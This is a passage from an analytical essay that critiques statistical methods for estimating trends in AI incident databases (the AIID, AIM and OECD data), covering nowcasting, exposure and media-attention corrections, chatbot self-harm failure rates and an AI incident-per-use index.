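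Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, corrected for under-reporting without using repeat reports. They studied street flooding in 2,221 New York neighbourhoods after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Floods tend to affect adjacent areas, so a neighbourhood that reports nothing while all its neighbours report flooding has probably flooded too.

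A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In one neighbourhood, the state of the surrounding area implies a 90 per cent chance of flooding, and residents report 30 per cent of floods. If nobody reports one, the chance that it flooded anyway is

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 86%

In a neighbourhood surrounded by dry streets, the initial chance of flooding was 10 per cent, and the same lack of reports lowers it to 7 per cent. The full model estimates all the neighbourhoods together and lets the reporting probability vary with residents' characteristics.

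Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm, and it predicted later reports better than the alternatives they tried. This is a useful test, but it can't confirm floods that nobody reported. The researchers also found higher reporting rates in areas with more white residents and more owner-occupied homes.

By analogy, an analyst might treat countries that use the same chatbot as neighbours. If users in nine countries reported a dangerous failure and users in a tenth reported none, the tenth would be worth investigating. This is only a proposal, and AI incidents have no physical rule, like water flowing downhill, that predicts where else they should occur. The nine countries might have similar reports because their newspapers copied one another, or the chatbot might behave differently in the tenth country's language.

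### Trying the method on the AIID and AIM

Applying capture–recapture to the AIID and AIM would underestimate the total number of incidents. Volunteers compile the AIID and software compiles AIM, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that both gather news reports about individual incidents, so a widely covered incident is likely to be in both.

Differences in scope would instead raise the estimate, because general warnings and duplicate entries inflate AIM's count. Suppose 100 of the 300 entries on list B are warnings or duplicates. Removing them cuts the estimate from 1,000 to 667. An analyst would therefore have to apply the same definition of an incident to both databases before counting.

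Matching would be difficult even then. A robotaxi crash has a date and a street, but an anonymous victim of voice-cloning fraud may appear in two articles with different details. If the AIID has one incident for a campaign of deepfakes and AIM has an entry for each video, it isn't clear how many matches to count. Shared sources push the estimate down, while missed matches push it up. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the estimate can't safely be called a minimum or a maximum.

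Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, combined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They excluded duplicates, but capture–recapture needs that overlap, so these totals can't be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from all three. Researchers who merge databases could make such estimates possible by publishing the number of matches for each pair of databases and for all three.

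Another option is to follow Zens and Sigman and use the AIID alone, sorting its sources into types such as news, court documents and company statements. Their assumption about source types would be harder to defend here because AIID volunteers don't search exhaustively, so a missing court document may only mean that nobody looked for one. If volunteers often stop after finding the first type of source, the types will seem to overlap less than they do, and the estimate will be too high.

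Comparing the AIID and AIM could at best show how many incidents appeared in the news. That would help to separate the effect of the databases' collecting effort from the effect of press coverage, but it would not count incidents that the press missed. If AIM contained every incident in the AIID, for example, the formula would give a total equal to AIM's own count, as if AIM were complete. Both databases would still omit the rejected loan applicants whom no journalist heard about.

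A constant *k*, like a constant reporting probability, cancels out of a trend. But suppose both databases begin using the same news feed, and *k* rises from 2 to 3. If 2,000 incidents occurred each year, the estimate would fall by a third, from 1,000 to 667, even though the number of incidents had not changed.

A narrower study with a better second list would be more convincing. It could cover court filings that contain citations invented by a chatbot, because case numbers make these easy to match. Researchers could search the records of randomly chosen courts for such filings and check which ones were also in the AIID. Random selection would make the two lists independent by design, whatever newspapers the AIID's volunteers read. If 6 of 150 filings found this way were in the AIID, the database's reporting probability would be about 4 per cent, and 40 filings in the AIID would imply about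 1,000 in all. With only 6 matches, that estimate would be very rough, and it would leave out every invented citation that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer had noticed.

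## Can AI incident counts be corrected for delay, growth in use and media attention?

An analyst with only one database can still try to estimate the main distortions separately and remove them from its counts. Abraham, Chen and six colleagues (2026), including AIID founder Sean McGregor, tried this on the AIID in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Health agencies track epidemics using case counts that arrive late, depend on how many people get tested and jump when a disease is in the news. The researchers used these agencies' methods to correct incident counts for reporting delay, growth in use and media attention, and then sorted each kind of incident into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". They concluded that models like theirs are inadequate for judging risk unless experts who know the technology interpret the results.

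### Estimating incidents that nobody has reported yet

The reporting delay is the time between an incident and its entry in the record. It makes recent months look quieter than they will once the late reports arrive. Epidemiologists deal with this by nowcasting, which means estimating the full count from the part that has already come in:

estimated count = incidents recorded so far ÷ share usually recorded by this point

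If the database has 12 incidents from last month, and 60 per cent of incidents usually arrive that quickly, the estimate is 20.

The share of incidents usually recorded by a given time is estimated from past delays. For self-driving cars, the delay averaged 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are very long. If their fitted values are in days, half of the delays are shorter than about 17 days, but 18 per cent are longer than six months. The researchers corrected only the counts for the last six months, so under this distribution the counts for slightly older months would still be too low.

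Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, enter the database much faster. For incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days. Abraham and colleagues corrected the counts for the last four months and allowed the correction to multiply the newest month's count by up to five. A factor near five would be hard to reconcile with a median delay of one day, because about half or more of a month's incidents should already be in the database when the month ends.

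Nowcasting, like the Storm Prediction Center's adjustment of tornado counts, leaves a month with no reports at zero. It is also unstable when few reports have arrived. If a fifth of a month's incidents have usually been reported by that point, each new report adds five incidents to the estimate. Delays may also look shorter than they are, because an incident from August can't show a two-year delay in data that end in September.

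Most importantly, nowcasting only predicts what the database will eventually contain. It can't account for incidents that are never recorded, because they have no reporting delay to measure. Some other incidents are recorded long after the correction window, such as the Kansas police lieutenant's case, which was added almost four years late.

### Dividing by use

The next correction divides the count by exposure. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report how many miles the cars drive autonomously. Abraham and colleagues had these figures for December 2020 to November 2024, when the cars drove 23.4 million miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents:

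39 ÷ 23.4 = 1.67 incidents per million miles

Some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, so the true rate for the state was lower. During those four years the monthly count was nearly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers took this as a sign that the amount of driving, rather than growing danger, explained the number of incidents. But the fall could easily be chance, because a trend at least this steep would appear about 27 per cent of the time if the true rate had been constant.

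Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues needed a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they couldn't measure. They used GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "star" a project to bookmark it. They counted the stars of eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use:

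exposure in month t = sum over all months s up to t of (new stars in s × 0.5^((t − s) / 24))

A star from two years ago counts as half a star, and one from four years ago as a quarter. The result is then rescaled to run from 10 to 100.

Stars reflect programmers' interest, so they miss everyone who makes deepfakes with a commercial app. A project can also gain stars because it was in the news, and dividing by stars then removes some of the effect of media attention along with the effect of use. A more serious problem is that the rescaling makes the highest exposure exactly ten times the lowest, regardless of how much the use of deepfake tools grew.

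### Subtracting media attention

To measure attention, Abraham and colleagues used Google Trends, which scores how often people search for a term from 0 to 100. They fitted a regression that predicts the number of deepfake incidents in each month:

log(μ_t) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃M_t + log(E_t)

Here, μ_t is the expected count and E_t is exposure. M_t is how many standard deviations searches for "deepfake" were above or below their average. The terms with b₁ and b₂ let the expected count follow a smooth curve over time. Because the coefficient of log(E_t) is fixed at 1, doubling exposure doubles the expected count.

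The estimate of b₃ was 0.633. A month with search interest one standard deviation above average, or about 24 points on the index, would therefore have 1.88 times as many recorded incidents (exp(0.633)) as a similar month with average interest. The correction treats 15 incidents in such a month as equivalent to 8 in a month with average interest. But the effect was not statistically significant. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of 0.85 to 4.19 for the multiplier, so those 15 incidents could be equivalent to about 4 to 18.

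The researchers then compared each month's nowcast count, y_t, with the prediction:

excess risk = log(y_t / E_t) − log(μ_t / E_t) = log(y_t / μ_t)

A positive value means there were more incidents than exposure, attention and the time curve predict. As with the straight line fitted to tornado counts, a smooth rise in harm does not show up in the excess, because the time curve rises with it.

Abraham and colleagues did not correct their self-driving car incident counts for media attention. They argued that bursts of coverage after a crash are short and don't systematically bias reporting.

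### Finding regimes and naming phases

The six phases describe how a type of harm might develop, by analogy with an infectious disease. Rules assign each month to a phase based on its level (how far it is above or below the average month) and its trend over three months.

| Phase | Intended meaning | Level | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents | Zero incidents | Any |
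| Rare occurrence | Incidents have begun to appear sporadically | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use | Any | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents persist at a high rate | High | Flat or falling |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards limit them | Middle | Flat or falling |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Low | Flat or falling |

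The rules overlap, since a month with a low but rising level fits two phases. They also don't account for safeguards, so a month counts as "mitigated" if its level is low or moderate and not rising, even if no one has done anything about the harm.

The researchers also looked for changes of regime, which are points where a series starts to behave differently. One method, PELT, compares different ways of cutting the series into segments. For each way, it adds up the squared distances between each month's count and its segment's average, then adds a penalty for every cut so that it doesn't cut after every month. For monthly counts of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, the squared distances from the overall average of 3 add up to 24. A single cut in the middle reduces them to zero, so if the penalty is 3, the total falls from 24 to 3 and PELT makes the cut.

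The other method, a hidden Markov model, assumes that each month is in one of several unobserved states, such as calm or crisis. Each state has its own typical count and chances of changing into another state, and the model estimates which state each month was probably in. Abraham and colleagues used six states for the self-driving incidents, but the monthly counts ranged only from 0 to 4. The model assigned roughly one state to each count, so they didn't rely on it for the phases.

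### Self-driving cars: a check against compulsory reports

The self-driving data consisted of 75 incidents and 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. In 57 per cent of the months there were no incidents at all, and the other 55 months averaged fewer than 1.4. (The researchers also tried weighting incidents by severity, but the phases depend on unweighted counts.)

With so few incidents, the results depend heavily on where the boundary between a middle and a high level is set. A month with a single incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above average, so it counts as high with a boundary of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. The paper gives the boundary as 0.3, but its main results match 0.5. At 0.5, 10 per cent of months fall into the "endemic, unmitigated" phase. At 0.3, the share rises to 30 per cent in the paper's own sensitivity test.

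California also requires companies to report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. This let Abraham and colleagues compare the AIID with a much fuller record from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The most the AIID recorded in any month was 4 incidents, compared with 22 collisions in the California record.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant, so reporting delay doesn't explain the mismatch.

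Some of the mismatch was unavoidable. Suppose that collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and that a database records a random 6 per cent of them. The correlation between its monthly counts and the true ones would be only about 0.36, because chance dominates such small numbers. The actual correlation was a third of that, so the AIID probably isn't close to a random sample of California's collisions. This is unsurprising, because it favours newsworthy events and includes some from other states. But the comparison mainly tests month-to-month changes, and a sparse record could track those poorly while still getting a ten-year trend roughly right.

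The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two classifications achieve:

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

The score could not have been high, because 54 per cent of the AIID's months were empty and the rules never classed a month of compulsory reports as empty. But even in the 39 months when the AIID had an incident, the phases matched in only 13.

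PELT detected three regime changes in the AIID series and five in the collision reports, and only two coincided. Cruise, a robotaxi company, stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID series showed no sign of this drop. Its average level of self-driving incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the burst of press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but it is an awkward result for researchers who had assumed that such bursts don't bias the series.

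The researchers then read the AIID's reports to see what an expert could infer without the compulsory record. They left out Tesla's cars, which a human driver supervises. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so new deployments should explain most changes in the number of incidents. They picked out three events: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that injured several people, and the dragging case. The last two roughly mark the start and end of the period with the most collisions.

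Abraham and colleagues conclude that a knowledgeable reader can find changes that the statistics miss. This may be true, but their evidence is weak. They already knew the industry's history, and the nearest breaks in the collision reports came in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before their dates. They also assume that cars rarely become less safe, but whether that is true is much of what a regulator would want to find out. A better test would use outside experts who had never seen the collision data.

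### Deepfakes: did harm change level in 2022?

Deepfakes have no compulsory record to check estimates against, so Abraham and colleagues could only test whether their result held under different settings. Their data covered 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero until the end of 2022, then rose sharply in 2023. The excess risk appeared to change earlier, in March 2022, and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean for the next 43 months. The researchers concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic, rising to a new level and staying there instead of receding.

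The estimated date of the change depends on the analysis settings. With a lower penalty, PELT divides the series into five segments instead of three, and the main jump moves to January 2023. In a separate test of the exposure index, the break fell in September 2021 or February 2022, depending on how steeply the index discounted older stars. The paper links March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its list of tools describes Roop as the trigger for an explosion in 2023.

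Months with no incidents cause another difficulty, because excess risk is a logarithm and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Before March 2022 the AIID recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so at least 70 per cent of months had none. The paper doesn't explain how it handled those months, which make up most of the baseline.

The corrections can also hide a rise in recorded incidents, as the five-segment version shows. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier segment, yet the excess risk was almost exactly average. Abraham and colleagues explain that deepfake tools had become much more available, so incidents per unit of availability had returned to their old level. They leave open whether this reflects a real improvement.

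Their own figures don't support that explanation. The count had grown about 66-fold since the first segment, while the rescaled exposure index could not have grown more than tenfold. Incidents per unit of exposure must therefore have risen at least fivefold, even allowing for rounding. The attention term and the time curve must account for the rest of the increase, and the curve represents long-term growth that a reader would want to know about.

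The policy findings rest on even less data. Abraham and colleagues report that excess risk fell significantly after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, but that international agreements had no clear effect. They compared the three months before each event with the three months after. In 2020 the AIID was gaining about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so the TikTok result depends on perhaps one or two incidents. A change in search interest could have produced much of the reported drop.

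Forecasts of the monthly count for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents, depending on the method. The AIID recorded far more deepfake incidents after 2022 than before, but this is already clear from the raw count.

Abraham and colleagues still consider the deepfake result sound enough to inform a diagnosis, though not to make one. In their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, they describe the framework as a way to structure expert judgement, not replace it. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that nowcasting was possible "but also super hard".

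### When harm causes the attention

The attention correction assumes that public interest leads people to report more incidents, but incidents also create public interest. Abraham and colleagues note that a single case, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, can multiply worldwide attention tenfold.

The AIID can itself add to public attention. In 2026 Atherton wrote on its blog that fraud using deepfakes had become a default business model. Four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues use the episode to show how much the public wants such verdicts and how carefully they should be made. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) lists the newspaper's use of the analysis among the database's achievements. Some readers of that headline presumably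 searched for "deepfake", and the regression would then discount the incidents behind the story because of those searches.

In an invented example, recorded deepfake incidents and searches for deepfakes both double. This could be because deepfakes harm twice as many people, and the victims' stories prompt more searches. It could also be because a television drama about deepfakes makes people curious and victims more likely to come forward.

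| | Month 1 | Month 2, if harm doubled | Month 2, if reporting doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Reporting probability | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Search index | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Count after attention correction | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose that in the many similar months used to fit the regression, the count doubled whenever the index doubled. The regression then halves the count for month 2 in both versions, because the recorded data are identical. This is right if the television drama caused the increase, but if harm doubled, the corrected count wrongly shows no increase.

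Using the previous month's searches instead would not solve the problem, because a wave of fraud can last for many months and keep attracting searches. A more cautious analyst could report both the corrected and uncorrected counts, which give a range if attention never discourages reporting and harm never reduces attention. In the example, harm rose by between 0 and 100 per cent, provided that nothing else affected reporting.

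To narrow the range, researchers need to find periods when media attention changed for reasons other than AI harm. For example, a football World Cup may push AI stories out of the news for a few weeks. If fewer incidents from those weeks reach the database, the shortfall is a rough measure of the effect of coverage, as long as the tournament doesn't also change how many deepfakes people make. An election would be a poor choice because it would probably affect the number of deepfakes as well as the news.

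California's compulsory collision reports offer a more direct test. Researchers could check whether a larger share of the reported collisions reached the AIID in months with heavy media coverage of self-driving cars than in months with little coverage. Because the reports establish how many collisions happened, a larger share in the months with heavy coverage would point to better reporting instead of more harm. Both tests are still proposals.

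### Comparing shares of coverage

The OECD's study of AIM's 14 themes tracks each theme's share of the coverage, so it does not have to estimate the effect of attention. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD reports that some shares increased, some declined, and some rose and fell intermittently.

Shares have the advantage of staying the same when journalists' interest in every kind of AI incident grows equally. If that interest doubled every count, a theme with 18 of 100 entries would have 36 of 200, which is still 18 per cent.

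The disadvantage is that a share can't show whether the number of incidents is rising. If privacy accounts for 18 per cent of 100 incidents in one year and 8 per cent of 300 in the next, its share falls by more than half, but the number of privacy incidents rises from 18 to 24. The shares also add up to 100 per cent, so a wave of deepfake incidents would lower the share of every other theme, even if the number of incidents in those themes stayed the same.

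Media attention also does not rise equally for every theme, since news outlets' preferences change. Duplicate entries can further inflate the count for a popular theme, because a story with more coverage has more chances to be recorded twice. In October 2026, OECD software created two entries on consecutive days about serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. It classified one entry as a hazard and the other as an incident.

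The OECD has also given two different accounts of how incidents have changed as a share of all AI news. On its monitor's page, it says the share has fallen. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing but that their rate relative to all AI-related events was stable. The two statements may cover different periods. If the rate was stable, incidents were growing as fast as AI news in general, which could still be very fast.

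Comparing two themes is more informative when the press treats them alike. Voice-cloning fraud against companies and against families might be such a pair, though someone would have to check that interest in both had grown at the same rate. Suppose recorded cases rose from 20 to 60 for companies and from 20 to 30 for families, which are growth factors of 3 and 1.5. Any change in reporting that affected both equally would cancel out, so the growth factor for actual cases would be twice as large for companies as for families, but the comparison would not show whether either type of fraud had grown at all.

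## Is AI harm per use rising or falling?

Dividing an incident count by a measure of use leaves the count's reporting bias in the result. Mengesha and colleagues try to reduce this bias by estimating the number of harmful events from the best available source, which often isn't an incident database. They then classify the trend by comparing the growth of that number with the growth of exposure. In their main case, on chatbots and self-harm, harm per conversation nearly halved between 2024 and 2025, but that result depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own models.

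### Writing the question first

The analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

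A question's wording determines which incidents match it. A question about teenagers who died after using a chatbot would exclude adults and people who survived. If a search finds many partial matches and few full ones, the question may be too narrow.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
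| 1 | A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree |

We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases usually provide only a lower bound on harm. A language model searches them for matches, and if it finds fewer than three full matches in either period, the procedure does not estimate a trend from that database.

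Finally, the directions of the two trends determine the classification.

| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Classification | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating | Protect the people still at risk |
| Falling | Falling | Receding | Continue what seems to be working |
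| Either trend unclear | Either trend unclear | Unclassifiable | Look for better evidence |

"Mitigating" refers to harm per unit of exposure, so total harm can still rise. If exposure triples and harm per unit halves, total harm rises by 50 per cent.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues arrived at these estimates for the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
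| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

They classified the trend as mitigating, with 58.6 per cent of the probability. Yet the estimated number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds.

Nobody counted those responses. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by the share they assumed had gone badly:

harmful responses = conversations × assumed failure rate

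Dividing by the number of conversations gives back the assumed failure rate. If there had been 40 million conversations in 2024 and 120 million in 2025, harm per conversation would still have fallen from 0.60 to 0.33. The conversation estimate helps show that exposure rose, but it provides no evidence that chatbots became safer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to automated grading, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version.

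Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the ratio of acceptable to harmful responses went from 40:60 to 80:20 to 92:8 as models improved, and they applied OpenAI's results to other companies' chatbots. The 40:60 ratio gives the 2024 failure rate of 0.60. The 2025 average of 0.33 is higher than the rates of 0.20 and 0.08 that the later ratios give, so it must include many conversations at the 0.60 rate.

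OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". A response could also fail OpenAI's standards without encouraging self-harm. The estimate of 4 million harmful responses is therefore probably much too high.

The databases contain few matching entries. The AIID had two for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many conversations. The two entries for 2024 are too few to establish a trend under the three-match rule.

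The count of individual cases alone rose from two to six, the same threefold growth as in conversations. Taken literally, that would mean harm per conversation did not change. But one more case in 2024 would have cut the growth to twofold, and by 2025 lawsuits had made such cases more likely to come to light.

### When a constant error cancels out

A constant reporting probability cancels out of a trend, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that other errors do too if the method of measurement stays the same. Suppose the tests overstate the failure rate tenfold in both years. The true rates would be 6 and 3.3 per cent instead of 60 and 33, and harm per conversation would still have fallen by 44 per cent. In general,

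measured change = true change × (error factor in year 2 ÷ error factor in year 1)

where the error factor is the measured value divided by the true one, and each change is a ratio of year 2 to year 1. For an incident database, the error factor is the reporting probability.

The researchers acknowledge that the reporting probability often changes. Chance can also obscure the trend when there are few incidents, and a kind of harm that never enters the database has no recorded trend. Comparing whole years would miss a problem that appeared and disappeared within a single year.

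OpenAI's tests could also have a changing error factor, because improvement on hard conversations may not carry over to ordinary ones. In an invented example, 2 per cent of real conversations are as difficult as the tests. The old model fails 60 per cent of the difficult ones and the new model fails 8 per cent, but both fail 3 per cent of the rest. The overall failure rate falls from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent, a drop of about a quarter, while the tests show a drop of 87 per cent.

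Other results from OpenAI support the direction of the change, though not its size. Mental health clinicians who graded responses to difficult self-harm conversations found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If the older model failed 60 per cent of the time, that reduction would leave a failure rate of 29 per cent rather than 8. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of responses across the mental health topics they graded.

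OpenAI also estimated a 65 per cent reduction in undesired self-harm responses as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. This estimate is more relevant than the test results because it appears to describe real use. But OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates behind it, and it compares versions of OpenAI's models within 2025, not 2024 with 2025.

OpenAI set the standards, trained its models to meet them and graded the results, so the models may have improved more by its standards than they would by someone else's. OpenAI also warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing.

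Extending the grades to other companies may matter less for the direction of the trend. Suppose half of the conversations in 2025 were with other companies' chatbots, which still failed 60 per cent of the time. The average failure rate would then be 47 per cent, still below the 60 per cent for 2024. Those chatbots would have had to fail 87 per cent of the time to keep the average from falling. But this assumes that they failed 60 per cent of the time in 2024, and OpenAI's tests provide no evidence of that.

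### What the 58.6 per cent means

Mengesha and colleagues measure each trend as a logarithm, so that no change is zero:

- exposure trend = ln(12 / 4) = 1.10
- harm trend = ln(4 / 2.4) = 0.51
- harm-per-exposure trend = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59

Each of the four estimates has an uncertainty factor, *u*. The true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. With *u* = 2, for example, an estimate of 4 million harmful responses has a range of 2 to 8 million. Software draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is within 0.05 (about 5 per cent) of zero.

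A further adjustment lowers the probabilities when the direction of a trend is uncertain. Suppose exposure rises in every draw, while harm per exposure falls in 80 per cent of draws and rises in 20 per cent. The difference, 60 per cent, is divided between mitigating and escalating in the same proportions, so mitigating gets 48 per cent and escalating gets 12 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent goes to unclassifiable.

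By the same arithmetic, a final figure of 58.6 per cent would mean that harm per conversation fell in about 85 per cent of draws. If the inputs are right, the result is therefore further from even odds than it looks.

The inputs are the main source of doubt, and the method has no formula for choosing *u*. An analyst who worries that OpenAI's tests don't represent ordinary conversations has to guess how much to widen the range.

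The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If their estimate of conversations in 2025 is too high, their estimate of harmful responses is too high by the same factor, and harm per conversation doesn't change. Independent draws therefore add uncertainty that the calculation doesn't have. It would make more sense to simulate the failure rate directly, with a range wide enough to cover the doubts about OpenAI's grades.

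### When attackers control the exposure

Exposure is especially hard to estimate for deliberate harm, because criminals don't publish how many attacks they attempt. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches after attackers used AI against them. They found one matching AIID entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the year to October 2025.

They also consulted annual breach reports from Verizon, an American telecoms company. Confirmed breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The researchers thought the fall was probably noise, partly because different organisations contribute data each year. Firm size was unknown for most breaches (648 in the earlier year and 892 in the later one).

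None of the sources separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and none counted the attacks that failed. Mengesha and colleagues thought both attacks and AI use had probably increased, but they labeled the trend unclassifiable.

The classification of deepfake investment scams depends heavily on how exposure is defined. An earlier version of the paper counted everyone a scammer could reach, about 249 million American adults with internet access. That number was stable while recorded harm rose, so the researchers classified the scams as escalating.

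The July 2026 version instead defines exposure as contact with the scams themselves. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, though only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Cybersecurity firms reported much faster growth in deepfake attacks, including a 1,300 per cent increase in attempts against call centres. Mengesha and colleagues thought scam attempts were more likely than not growing faster than harm, which would make the trend mitigating. But they judged the evidence too weak and changed the classification to unclassifiable.

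Harm per adult measures the public's risk of losing money to a deepfake scam, while harm per attempt measures how often the scams succeed. If attempts rise tenfold and the success rate halves, five times as many people lose money, so calling that "mitigating" would wrongly reassure the public. Harm per adult is therefore the more useful measure for consumer protection.

The earlier version also classified voice-clone fraud as escalating. The AIID had 11 matching incidents for 2022–23 and 101 for 2024–25, while the number of adults with a phone hardly changed. Losses to all impostor scams reported to the US Federal Trade Commission rose by only 9 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Both figures could be right, because criminals may have switched to cloned voices from other methods, but some of the rise in the AIID could also come from better reporting. The number of calls made with cloned voices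 is unknown, so harm per call could not be classified.

The newer simulation would have trouble even with harm per adult, because it labels any draw with flat exposure unclassifiable. If fraud rose tenfold in a stable population, most draws would get that label. The paper's formal definition of "escalating" allows flat exposure, but its verbal definition requires exposure to grow. An analyst could avoid the problem by reporting the trend in harm per exposure separately, whether or not exposure changed.

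### An index of incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* asks a broader question: whether incidents involving generative and other advanced AI are growing faster than its use. Its index, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines four series for incidents:

- relevant AIID incidents
- OpenAI's disclosures, including content moderation and child-safety reports
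- Anthropic's disclosures, including banned accounts and child-safety reports
- lawsuits involving generative or advanced AI, mostly American

The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, business spending on access to AI models, and the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that models process. The company scaled each series relative to 2023 and then averaged them, giving business spending double weight because the other series mostly describe consumers.

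From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its initial level and the usage index rose to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 0.196 times their 2023 level, a drop of about 80 per cent.

The ratio fell by between 69 and 89 per cent when any one series was left out. It fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two series. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so the incident index contained only the companies' disclosures. In that case, the ratio rose to 145.8 times its starting level, which the paper attributes to missing data for 2023. These checks show that the fall doesn't depend on any one source, but they can't detect a bias that several sources share.

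The exact figures also need caution because they don't fit the paper's description of the indices as simple averages. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, but leaving out the AIID raised the incident index by 58 per cent, from 3.77 to 5.94. The missing 2023 data probably caused this mismatch too, but the paper doesn't specify how the calculation handled them.

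The paper lists biases in each series. The table shows how they would affect the apparent fall in incidents per unit of use.

| Series | Bias | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Growing attention adds reports | Too small |
| AIID | Familiar failures go unreported | Too large |
| Company disclosures | Better detection finds more violations | Too small |
| Company disclosures | Totals include prevented harm and duplicate notices | Too small, according to the paper |
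| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market as well as harm | Direction not given |
| Business spending | Prices fall, so each dollar buys more use | Too small |
| User numbers | They don't show how heavily people use AI | Direction not given |
| Tokens | Reasoning models use many more tokens for small gains | Too large |
| Tokens | More efficient models need fewer tokens | Too small |

If news fatigue outweighs growing attention in the AIID, as the paper suggests, the apparent improvement is too large. The paper also claims that prevented harm and duplicates make the fall look too small. This is doubtful, because each series is divided by its 2023 value, so a constant share of them would cancel out. They would have this effect only if their share had grown.

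If incidents per unit of use stayed level, the share of incidents that these sources capture must have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Such a drop is conceivable for routine chatbot errors that no longer make news. It is harder to believe for lawsuits, which rose only about threefold, because lawyers had more reason to look for AI cases in 2025 than in 2023.

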